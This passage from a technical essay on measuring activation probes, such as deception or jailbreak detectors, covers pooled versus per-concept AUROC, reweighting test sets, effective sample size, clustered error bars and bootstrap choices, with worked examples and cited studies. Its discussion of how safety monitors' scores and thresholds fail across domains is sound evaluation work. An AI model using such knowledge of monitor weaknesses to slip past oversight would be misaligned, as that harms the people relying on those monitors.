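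A probe can rank examples perfectly within each concept and still rank them poorly when scores are pooled across concepts. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that puts every positive above every negative in its own group, but gives each group a separate range of values, so that every example in one group outscores every example in the next. The AUROC within each group is 1, but if the classes are balanced, only half of the positive-negative pairs across groups are in the right order.

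On the running example's test set, a score like this would have a pooled AUROC of 0.65 + 0.35 / 2, or 0.825. If the five concepts had 200 examples each, λ would be 0.2 and the pooled AUROC only 0.60. Oversampling concept A therefore hides much of the problem. It also inflates accuracy, because a threshold chosen to suit A would correctly classify all of A's examples and half of every other concept's, giving an accuracy of 90% on the uneven test set and 60% on the even one.

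Real activation scores show this problem in a milder form. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, used the difference between average activations to detect violations of written rules in 20 regulatory domains. When they took the direction from one domain and tested it in another, the average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. But thresholds set to flag 5% of compliant cases in the original domain flagged a median of 7% in the new domain, and between 26% and 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Averaging each domain's AUROC can't reveal this, because moving all of a domain's scores up or down by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC.

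Negatives from different sources cause the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's internal activity to catch jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safety training. One detector, with thresholds set to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

When scores aren't comparable across concepts, pooling them can also change which of two methods looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty, which are not trained probes, on 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In 239 comparisons, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, but in 66 of these the other method had the higher pooled AUROC for some mix of the tasks. Many such reversals depend on how a correct answer is defined. Of 62 reversals found in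 the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions.

Replacing each score with its rank among scores from the same task removed all 66 reversals. A monitor could rank scores within each concept, or use a separate threshold for each, but either method requires knowing each conversation's concept. Ranking within concepts also discards any real information about which concepts contain more positives.

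Pooling also requires that all the scores come from the same probe. Leaving out each dataset in turn means training a new probe each time, and scores from different probes may have different baselines. Mozaffari and Nadi avoid this problem by comparing only examples scored by the same fitted classifier.

### Which question each score answers

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How well does the probe separate positives from negatives in a typical concept on the list? | Equal-weight mean of within-concept AUROCs |
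| How often does it order a same-concept pair correctly, if every such pair in the test set counts equally? | Pair-weighted mean of within-concept AUROCs |
| How often does a positive outscore a negative when both come from a stream with the test set's mix? | Pooled AUROC |

As with accuracy, the equal-weight mean is usually the right one for a claim that a probe detects deception in general. The pair-weighted mean is mainly useful for explaining a pooled AUROC.

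A pooled AUROC suits a monitor that ranks all conversations in one queue, but only if the test set has the same mix of concepts as the monitor's traffic and the same share of positives within each concept. The score that depends only on the concept has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 on the original examples of P and Q. This would fall to 0.50 if half of each concept's examples were positive, and to 0.10 if the shares of positives in P and Q were swapped. AUROC on a single concept stays the same when positives become rarer, but pooled AUROC can change if the share of positives falls more in some concepts than in others.

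To show that one threshold suits every concept, the researcher has to fix the threshold and measure recall and the false-positive rate on each concept separately. A high pooled AUROC does not show this, even with the right mix. At any threshold between 0 and 1, the score that depends only on the concept flags every negative in P and misses every positive in Q.

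## Reweighting scores and sampling unevenly on purpose

A pooled AUROC, like an overall accuracy, depends on how many examples of each concept are in the test set. Researchers can remove that dependence by choosing each concept's weight themselves. They can reweight the scores after a test or plan the weighting beforehand by deciding which examples to draw.

### Choosing target weights

To reweight a score, a researcher chooses the share t_k that each concept should have in the result, calculates the probe's score a_k on each concept separately, and adds up the products:

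reweighted score = t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + t_K a_K

These shares, the target weights, must sum to one. Equal target weights give the concept-weighted average. A team that knows its traffic can instead use each concept's share of that traffic. If errors on some concepts do more harm than others, the team can multiply each share by the harm of an error on that concept, then rescale the products to sum to one.

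Suppose 40% of the cases a monitor processes belong to concept A, 30% to B, and 10% each to C, D and E. A mistake on E does five times as much harm as a mistake on any other concept.

| Concept | Accuracy | Equal weights | Share of traffic | Share of traffic × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| B | 70% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| C | 66% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| D | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
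| E | 54% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Reweighted accuracy | | 69% | 77% | 70% |

The 70% in the last column means that the probe avoids 70% of the harm it would do if it got every case wrong.

A team that doesn't know how often each concept appears in its traffic can still report a range of accuracies. If A makes up between 20% and 60% of cases and the other four concepts share the rest equally, accuracy is between 69% and 82%. Whatever the weights, accuracy stays between 54% and 95%, the probe's lowest and highest scores on a single concept.

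Recall and the false-positive rate need separate target weights, one set for the positives in use and one for the negatives.

Researchers can also set weights at several levels. In its probe evaluation, *PRISM* gives each of 16 scenarios the same total weight, divided equally among five languages and then among the responses in each language. Every scenario has 160 responses, so the weights are unequal only where the judging models failed to agree on a label, and they keep a scenario from losing influence for that reason. The same approach would help with MASK, which supplies five of the ten deception sets that Natarajan and colleagues averaged. Giving one share to MASK as a whole and one to each of the other five sets would reduce MASK's weight from a half to a sixth.

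### From concept weights to example weights

A researcher can get the same result by weighting individual examples:

weight of an example of concept k = target share / sample share = t_k / s_k

With equal target weights, each example of A in the running example gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and each example of the other concepts gets 0.20 / 0.05, or 4. The 760 correct answers on A then count as 190 and the 125 on the other concepts count as 500, so the reweighted accuracy is 690 out of 1,000, or 69%.

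Example weights also work for scores that are not averages of concept scores, such as a pooled AUROC, where each positive-negative pair gets the product of its two examples' weights. The same ratio corrects for prevalence, with classes in place of concepts. If the test set is balanced and the target prevalence is 2%, positives get a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and negatives get 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96.

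Reweighting comes from survey sampling. *Construction of Weights in Surveys* (Haziza and Beaumont, 2017) describes how national statistical offices start by giving each respondent a weight of one divided by their probability of selection, so someone with a 1-in-200 chance represents 200 people. Adding up the weighted answers gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the population total, which is correct on average as long as everyone has some chance of selection. The unweighted estimate is biased when the chance of selection is correlated with the answer. Oversampling an easy concept inflates a probe's measured accuracy for the same reason.

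The two kinds of weight agree up to a constant factor. Suppose a population has T cases, and t_k·T of them belong to concept k. If a researcher draws n_k of those at random, each has a selection probability of n_k / (t_k·T). Since n_k = s_k·N, the inverse of this probability is (t_k / s_k)·(T / N), and T / N is the same for every example.

A researcher can turn the weighted total into an average by dividing it by either the known population size or the sum of the weights. The choice matters when chance determines how many examples of each kind enter the sample. Suppose a team has logs of 9,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 unusual ones, and keeps each ordinary one with probability 1% and each unusual one with probability 10%. It expects 90 ordinary conversations but gets 99, along with 100 unusual ones, and the probe classifies all 199 correctly. Dividing by the population size gives an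 accuracy of (99 × 100 + 100 × 10) / 10,000, or 109%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 10,900, gives 100%.

The second version is the normalised, or Hájek, estimator. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) describes it as slightly biased but often closer to the truth than Horvitz–Thompson, which can vary a lot even if every case has the same value. But the bias can be large when the rare, heavily weighted cases also have unusual values, and *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) points out that normalising doesn't always reduce the variance. The two versions are identical when the number of examples per concept is fixed, as in the running example.

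In *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, Wadekar and Reiter (2023) checked how well such weights correct a classifier's test scores. They treated 116,761 respondents to a US drug use survey as a complete population and drew 500 samples of 10,000 people, selecting those over 65 at about four times the rate of those under 50. In each sample, they trained classifiers on four-fifths of the people to predict illicit drug use in the past year, and tested them on the rest. Because they knew the answers for the whole population, they could compare the test scores with the true scores.

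| | Whole population | Unweighted test | Weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: recall | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.478 |
| Logistic regression: accuracy on negatives | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.914 |
| Balanced random forest: recall | 0.670 | 0.602 | 0.650 |
| Balanced random forest: accuracy on negatives | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.791 |

The weights remove almost all of the error for logistic regression and most of it for the random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The remaining error probably arises because the population includes the 8,000 people used for training, whom the forest classifies almost perfectly. Weighting lowered the forest's test AUROC from 0.804 to 0.792, further from the population value of 0.808.

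### What the weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples determine much of the result. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, cite a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, in which weighting increases the variance by a proportion cv². Here cv is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, is then:

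effective sample size = N / (1 + cv²) = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the running example with equal concept weights, this is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²), or about 308. The traffic weights in the table above give 385, and the harm weights give 265.

Wadekar and Reiter also analysed two real surveys with their original weights. The weights' coefficient of variation was 1.09 in the first survey and 0.52 in the second, so by Kish's formula the effective sample sizes are 46% and 79% of the actual sizes. Weighting changed a classifier's recall from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first survey, but only from 0.66 to 0.67 in the second.

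The formula has an equivalent form that shows where precision is lost:

1 / effective sample size = t₁²/n₁ + t₂²/n₂ + … + t_K²/n_K

For the running example, the sum is 0.00325, of which concept A contributes only 0.00005. Adding a million examples of A would therefore raise the effective sample size from 308 to 312. Adding 50 examples of each of the other four concepts would raise it to 606.

Kish's formula assumes that the results vary equally within every concept. The probe is nearly always right on A, so its results there vary less, and A's 800 examples are worth even less than the formula implies. A test set with the same number of examples for each concept would need only about 262 examples in total to match the precision of the reweighted score. Little and Vartivarian also stress that the formula measures only the variance that weighting adds and leaves out the bias it removes.

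### Discarding or copying examples

Instead of reweighting, a researcher could randomly cut every concept to 50 examples. The expected accuracy would still be 69%, now based on 250 examples. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.7. Throwing away three-quarters of the data costs so little because A's extra examples add almost nothing to an equally weighted score. (Discarding positives to imitate a low prevalence is far more wasteful, as Abbasi and colleagues found.)

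However, cutting A to 50 examples raises the standard error of A's own result from 0.8 to 3.1 points. The overall score also depends on which 50 examples remain. Cutting therefore makes sense when running or labelling the extra examples is expensive, but not when a researcher already has results for those examples.

A researcher could also copy each example of the small concepts 16 times, so that every concept has 800. This gives 69% again, but the copies add no information. Software that treated the 4,000 rows as independent examples would report a standard error of 0.7 points, when the true figure is still 2.7. Rewording the examples instead of copying them helps only to the extent that the probe can answer the reworded versions differently from the originals.

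### Drawing more examples where they help

Weights let researchers sample unevenly on purpose. Haziza and Beaumont write that survey designers do this mainly to get more precision for the same money and to learn more about groups of special interest. The general principle, according to *Adaptive Threshold Sampling* (2017), is to give the most informative items the highest probability of selection. A researcher who records those probabilities and divides by them keeps the estimate unbiased.

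An average over concepts is most precise when each concept's sample size is proportional to its target weight times the standard deviation of the probe's results on that concept. With 1,000 examples and equal target weights, the running example would have 102 examples of A and between 214 and 233 of each other concept, for a standard error of 1.35 points. Taking 200 of each gives a standard error of 1.39 points and doesn't require knowing the accuracies in advance, so equal numbers are a sensible default for an equally weighted score.

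Uneven sampling helps far more when positives are rare. Suppose a team has 100,000 conversations and can label only 1,000. The probe flags 1,000 of the 100,000. The team labels 500 of the flagged conversations and 500 of the 99,000 unflagged ones, and finds 100 lies among the flagged and one among the unflagged. Each labelled conversation has a weight of 2 if it was flagged and 198 if it wasn't.

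estimated recall = (100 × 2) / (100 × 2 + 1 × 198) = 50%

Without weights, recall would appear to be 100 / 101, or 99%. A uniform sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about four lies, too few for a useful estimate. But the estimate from the uneven sample is also very imprecise. It would have been 100% if the team had found no lies among the unflagged conversations, and 34% if it had found two. The team could improve the estimate by drawing more unflagged conversations with scores just below the threshold, where missed lies are most likely, and fewer with very low scores.

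Statistics Canada uses a similar two-phase design for rare populations. Haziza and Beaumont describe how it gave the long-form census to about a quarter of the population in 2016, then used the answers to select Aboriginal people for a more detailed survey. In a probe evaluation, any low-compute classifier that runs on all the traffic can serve as the first phase.

### Choosing which images people label

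*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) uses deliberately uneven sampling to score descriptions, such as "lizard", of neurons in image models. Earlier studies showed people only the images that activated a neuron most strongly, so they could not reveal whether a "lizard" neuron ignored many other lizards. The paper instead measures the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

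Computing the activations is easy, but finding which images contain the concept requires human labels. With three raters per image, labelling the whole set for one description would cost about $600. Most concepts are too rare for a small uniform sample to work. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing no positives, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

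Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) explains that this is the name for the Horvitz–Thompson method in work on computer simulation. Suppose a researcher wants the average of some quantity h over all images, where p is the probability of each image under uniform sampling. If the researcher instead draws images with probability q and averages h·p/q, the expected result is the same. The variance is lowest when q is proportional to |h|·p, because h·p/q then has the same magnitude for every draw.

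For a correlation, h is the product of the standardised activation and the standardised concept label. An image therefore matters most if it both activates the neuron strongly and contains the concept. The labels are unknown before the study, so Oikarinen and colleagues substituted predictions from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image:

q proportional to |standardised activation × standardised SigLIP score + 0.001|

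The small constant gives every image some chance of selection. After collecting the labels, the researchers multiplied each image's contribution by p/q.

They tested the method in simulations, with ImageNet's labels as the truth, and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where nine people labelled each of 300 images for five neurons. In both tests, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Sampling by activation alone did less well but still much better than uniform sampling, so it is useful when no lightweight model can predict the concept. The five neurons had clear concepts, and the simulations used the ImageNet category that best fitted each neuron, so the reduction could be smaller for vaguer concepts.

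The other problem was that individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Among 10,000 uniformly chosen images with ten positives, one rater would correctly mark about nine and wrongly mark about 1,300. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, starting from SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. If that estimate is 1% and two raters both say yes, the probability rises to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. If the estimate is 50%, the same two ratings raise it to 98%. Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed for a given accuracy by another factor of about five.

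Together, the two methods cut the cost of the evaluation from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five ways of generating descriptions on 100 neurons from each of two models, which gave 1,000 neuron-description pairs. Each pair needed 90 images, with two ratings per image. Based on the Mechanical Turk test, they expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 12% on average.

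A poor SigLIP prediction makes the sampling less efficient, but dividing by q still prevents bias. In Bayes' rule, a poor prediction changes the labels themselves, and nothing later corrects the error. This matters because the best method in the comparison, Linear Explanations, also used SigLIP to generate its descriptions. It still came first when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimate with a 1% starting probability for every image, but its lead on one model fell from 0.052 to 0.028. On the other model, the second and third methods swapped places.

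### Concepts with no examples

No weight can make up for a concept that is missing from the test set. In survey terms, its cases have a selection probability of zero, which Haziza and Beaumont call under-coverage. The researcher can still work out how much the missing concept could change the score. If it should have a target share t, and the reweighted score on the tested concepts is S, then:

lowest possible score = (1 − t)·S

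highest possible score = (1 − t)·S + t

The width of this range is t. If the running example should include a sixth kind of lie, weighted equally with the others, the probe's accuracy could be anywhere from 57.5% to 74.2%. If the sixth kind makes up 10% of the target population, the range is 62.1% to 72.1%. Reporting 69% for all six kinds would assume that the probe does as well on the sixth kind as it does on average on the other five.

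A probe can do worse than random guessing on a new kind of lie, as the one tested by Moustafa and colleagues did on knowledge denials, with an AUROC of 0.13. So it isn't safe to narrow the range by assuming that the probe at least matches random guessing on the missing concept.

When labels are missing, *PRISM* reports worst-case bounds on the effects of its interventions by giving the missing labels whichever values make an effect smallest or largest. The bounds are narrow if only a few labels are missing. For one of the models in its probe evaluation, 19 of 2,560 responses had no usable label, which could change an unweighted accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

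### Unrepresentative examples and wrong labels

Reweighting corrects the mix of concepts but assumes that each concept's test examples resemble the cases of that concept in use. If all 800 examples of A come from one template, the score for A measures performance only on that template, even when A is weighted by its exact share of the traffic. Likewise, reweighting the usual AgentDojo test could not have shown how often probes flag clean twins, because that test contained none.

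A researcher can partly address this by splitting concepts into narrower groups, such as lies in short and long conversations, and setting a target share for each. Survey statisticians similarly adjust their weights to match known population totals for age, gender or region. But narrower groups have fewer examples, so the weights become more uneven and the effective sample size falls.

Wrong labels are most damaging where the weights are largest. In the example with 100,000 conversations, suppose the labellers mistakenly mark five of the 500 unflagged conversations as lies, an error rate of 1%. Each mistake counts as 198 missed lies, and estimated recall falls from 50% to 14%. Labelling more conversations at the same error rate would not correct this. It would be better to have several people check every unflagged conversation marked as a lie.

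### Limiting very large weights

Survey statisticians often cap large weights. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (Zong, Zhu and Zou, 2018) replaces every selection probability below a chosen threshold with the threshold itself. This adds some bias but can reduce total error, because a single unlikely case no longer dominates the estimate.

Capping works less well if the weights are closely related to the scores. In the running example, capping the weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 308 to 424 and reduces the standard error from 2.7 to 2.3 points. But it also raises A's share of the total weight from a fifth to a third, which moves the accuracy from 69% to 73.3%. This adds a bias of 4.3 points while reducing the standard error by less than half a point. Haziza and Beaumont recommend trimming or smoothing weights when they vary widely but have little to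 do with the quantity of interest, which is rarely the case when a test set's largest concept is also by far the easiest.

### Pulling small concepts towards the mean

When a concept has few examples, its score may be high or low mostly by chance. Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each concept's score towards the mean m of all concepts:

pooled score = λ_k·a_k + (1 − λ_k)·m, with λ_k = τ² / (τ² + v_k)

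Here v_k is the variance in concept k's score due to chance, and τ² is the variance of the true scores between concepts. A concept with many examples has a small v_k, so its λ is close to 1 and its score barely moves. The score of a concept with few examples moves further, especially if the concepts seem similar in difficulty.

In the running example, the variance of the five observed accuracies is 0.0248. Subtracting 0.0037, the average variance due to chance, gives an estimate of 0.0211 for τ². Partial pooling then leaves A at 95% and raises E from 54% to 57%. If E had only ten examples, with the same mean and τ², its pooled accuracy would be 62%.

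These pooled scores are biased towards the mean. They are usually closer to the truth on average across many concepts, but they can be badly wrong for an unusual one. This bias is dangerous in a safety monitor because it makes the probe look better on the concepts it detects worst. In this example, pooling also raises the equally weighted average slightly, from 69% to 70%, because the three concepts below the mean have few examples and move up towards it, while A, far above the mean, hardly moves.

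The result also depends on which concepts the researcher pools. Without A, the other four accuracies differ by little more than chance would produce, so the estimate of τ² drops to 0.0003. Pooling then moves E to 62%, close to the four concepts' mean of 62.5%. The data from five concepts can't show whether 57% or 62% is the better estimate. With hundreds of concepts, as in AxBench, a researcher can estimate τ² much more reliably, and partial pooling is a good way to identify the concepts a probe is really less accurate on. With only five, the unpooled score and the number of examples are more informative.

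## Error bars when a few concepts supply most of the data

The standard error of a probe's score depends on what researchers would resample if they repeated the test. New examples of the same five kinds of lie would change the running example's score a little, but five new kinds of lie could change it a lot.

### Three standard errors for one test

Suppose first that the 1,000 examples are independent draws from a population with the test's mix of concepts. The standard error of the example-weighted score is then:

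√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N) = √(0.885 × 0.115 / 1,000) = 0.010

The concept-weighted score needs a separate variance for each concept:

(1/5) × √(sum over concepts of a_k(1 − a_k) / n_k) = 0.027

This second figure applies when the five concepts are the only ones of interest. If they are a sample from a wider set, the standard error must also reflect how much accuracy varies between concepts. The five accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.157, so the standard error of their mean is 0.157 / √5, or 0.070.

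| Score | What a repeat would replace | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | The examples, drawn from the same mix | 1.0 points | 86.5% to 90.5% |
| 69% | The examples of each of the five concepts | 2.7 points | 64% to 74% |
| 69% | The concepts and their examples | 7.0 points | 49% to 89% |

The first two intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The third extends 2.78, a multiplier from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, because a standard error estimated from only five accuracies is imprecise. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, credits Ibragimov and Müller with this approach, which makes one estimate per group and treats the estimates as a small sample.

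Whether to use a standard error of 2.7 or 7.0 points depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that when researchers sample by group, adjusting for clustering is justified because the population contains groups that the sample doesn't. So 2.7 is enough for a claim about these five kinds of lie, but a claim about lying in general requires 7.0. If the five were a random half of a list of ten, the standard error for the whole list would be about 5.3.

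More examples of the same concepts would hardly narrow the third interval, because even unlimited examples would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points. Testing 20 concepts with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points and the interval to about ±7 points.

Even ±20 points may be too narrow. The calculation assumes that the concepts are a random sample, but researchers usually test the concepts for which data exist. It also assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed across concepts, and five values are too few to check this. Concept A alone accounts for two-thirds of the squared deviations from the mean.

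### Examples that repeat each other

The first two standard errors also assume that examples of the same concept are independent. If a researcher made all 800 examples of A from eight templates, with 100 examples each, a probe that fails on one example will often fail on others from the same template. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of a mean:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

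Here m is the number of examples per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two examples from the same template. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 99, or 20.8, and the 800 examples are worth about 38 independent ones. (This loss comes from correlation, unlike the loss of effective sample size from unequal weights.)

A single bad template can produce a correlation of 0.2. Suppose the probe gets 99 of 100 examples right on each of four templates, 98 on each of three others, and 70 on the last. That adds up to A's 760 correct answers, and the estimated ρ is 0.20.

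Making more examples from the same templates would not help. With 1,000 per template, the 8,000 examples would be worth about 40 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above 8 / 0.2 = 40. Spreading the original 800 over 80 templates would make them worth about 286 independent examples.

The correction matters most for the example-weighted average, which A dominates. It raises that average's standard error from about 1.0 to 2.9 points. The standard error of the concept-weighted average rises only from 2.7 to 2.8, because that average depends mostly on the four small concepts. It would rise much more if those concepts' examples also came from a few templates.

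### Miller's clustered standard error

A researcher usually doesn't know ρ, and templates may differ in size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the results themselves. Related examples form a cluster, such as all the questions about one passage of text or all the examples from one template:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over all pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster)

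SE is the ordinary standard error, which assumes independence. The score s_i is 1 if the answer to example i is right and 0 if wrong, s̄ is the mean score, and n is the number of examples. A product is positive when both examples score above the mean or both score below it, so examples that succeed and fail together increase the standard error. The sum counts each pair in both orders, and dividing by n² converts the variance of a total into the variance of a mean. The sum omits pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are drawn independently.

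If results within clusters are uncorrelated, the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one, because the products of different examples' deviations from the mean roughly cancel. If every example in a cluster has the same result, each cluster counts as one observation.

An equivalent formula is easier to calculate. For each cluster, the researcher subtracts the number of correct answers expected at the mean accuracy from the actual number and squares the difference. The researcher then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. In the example, A's templates differ from the expected 95 correct answers by +4 four times, +3 three times and −25 once. The clustered standard error is √716 / 800, or 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 if the examples were independent.

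Miller compared the two standard errors on three public tests of language models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten, so this increase implies a ρ of about 0.28. All three are tests of models' answers, and the correlation in a probe's results could be higher or lower.

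### Comparing two probes on the same examples

Miller also recommends calculating the difference between two systems' scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels. The same happens when two probes are tested on the same concepts. Suppose we run a second probe on the test in the running example.

| Concept | First probe | Second probe | Difference |
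|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | −1 |
| B | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| C | 66% | 72% | +6 |
| D | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| E | 54% | 60% | +6 |
| Concept-weighted average | 69% | 72.4% | +3.4 |

If the researcher treats the five concepts as a sample, the mean difference has a standard error of 1.3 points. Combining the two probes' separate standard errors, as though the probes had been tested on different concepts, would give 9.3. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.3 to +7.1 points, so the second probe is probably better on a typical concept, although the data don't quite rule out a tie. A researcher who looked only at the example-weighted scores, 88.5% and 88.6%, might think the choice of probe doesn't matter.

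### When one cluster dominates

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when one cluster has most of the data. Applying Miller's formula to the 88.5% score, with the five concepts as clusters, gives a standard error of 5.8 points. Another standard method, the jackknife, leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how far the score moves. Leaving out A lowers the score from 88.5% to 62.5%, while leaving out any other concept moves it by less than 2 points. The jackknife standard error is 23 points, about four times the one from Miller's formula.

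Miller's formula gives the lower figure because it measures each concept's distance from the overall mean, and A largely determines that mean. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the theory behind clustered standard errors assumes that no single cluster keeps a fixed share of the sample as the sample grows. Concept A makes up 80% of the sample here. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, 2023) derive a condition for the usual methods to work, and report that 77% of empirical articles from two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 violate it. One of their two remedies reweights the data by cluster size, which changes the estimate itself.

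Averaging over concepts is a simpler way to stop concept A from dominating the score. The jackknife standard error of the concept-weighted score is 7.0 points, the same as the third figure in the first table. A researcher who wants to generalise to new concepts should therefore report the concept-weighted score of 69% with this error bar.

### Too few examples or too few clusters

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals like Miller's are too narrow for small tests. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the mean of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues accept that this works with thousands of examples, but note that a large benchmark often consists of small sub-tasks that need separate analysis. A probe's test set has the same structure when it covers several concepts.

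To check the intervals, they simulated tests with known true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the 95% CLT intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, so they missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse for smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also did badly.

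The failure is easiest to see when a probe gets every example right or every example wrong. If it gets ten out of ten right, the CLT standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent right-or-wrong results, runs from 72% to 100%. A simple Bayesian alternative treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test. After the test, the distribution is Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong), and here its middle 95% runs from 72% to almost 100%.

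The choice of interval matters less for the small concepts in the running example. For E, the CLT interval is 40% to 68% and the Wilson interval is 40% to 67%. The simulated accuracies ranged from 0 to 1, and the CLT does worst near those extremes, so the 92.5% shouldn't be read as the coverage for a probe that is right 54% of the time.

Wilson intervals don't correct for repeated templates because they assume independent items, as Chandrahas (2026) warns in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations. A's Wilson interval, 93% to 96%, is far too narrow if A's examples come from the eight templates above. Treating the eight template accuracies as a small sample gives 95% ± 8.5 points. This range extends past 100%, another sign that symmetric intervals don't suit scores near that limit.

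Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation with clustered questions. Each test had an overall accuracy θ and a number d that controlled how similar the clusters were, from very different at small d to nearly alike at large d. They drew each cluster's accuracy from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, whose mean is θ, and then drew right and wrong answers at that accuracy. In small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered CLT intervals had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

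That method needs only a few lines of code:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their starting distributions, uniform for θ and Gamma(1, 1) for d.
2. Weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers in every cluster.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ as the interval.

When each cluster is a concept, θ is the mean accuracy over the wider set of concepts. The method therefore estimates the same quantity as the 69% ± 20, and its interval can't extend below 0% or above 100%.

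Its weakness is that the starting distribution for d matters when there are only five concepts. The spread estimated in the running example corresponds to a d of about 9, but under Gamma(1, 1) the probability of a value that high is roughly 1 in 9,000. That distribution puts most of its weight on values of d that imply much larger differences between concepts than these appear to have, which tends to widen the interval. The simulated tests drew d from this same distribution, which favours the method. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian intervals still had close to the right coverage with other distributions for θ, but they don't describe a similar check for d. A researcher with few concepts should try several starting distributions and report how much the interval changes.

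### Choosing what to resample

For AUROC and other scores without a simple formula, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw the same number of units as the test data contains, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The unit they draw determines which of the earlier questions they can answer with the interval.

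| Unit drawn | What stays fixed | Standard error of the 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Examples within each concept | Concepts and templates | 2.7 points |
| Templates within A, examples within B to E | Concepts | 2.8 points |
| Whole concepts | Neither | 6.3 points |

Drawing whole concepts gives 6.3 points instead of 7.0 because the bootstrap slightly underestimates the spread of a small sample. The interval shrinks more, to about 24 points wide, compared with 39 for the t-interval. Running 10,000 repetitions doesn't help because five concepts allow only 126 different resamples. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), which resamples five datasets, cautions that the resulting narrow intervals are not evidence of a large effective sample.

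Five clusters is well below the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a rule of thumb of about 50 in *GYROval*. They write that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

MacKinnon and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing among several possible levels of grouping, which are to use the largest groups available or to use the level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the first rule dangerous when there are few large groups, because the standard error is then often too small. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had this problem because its test sets were built from only three or four templates. It resamples templates and then items within each template, and reports the resulting intervals beside those from resampling items alone.

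The choice of resampling unit sometimes changes little. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models using 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six pairs from each of 200 contexts. Resampling contexts instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

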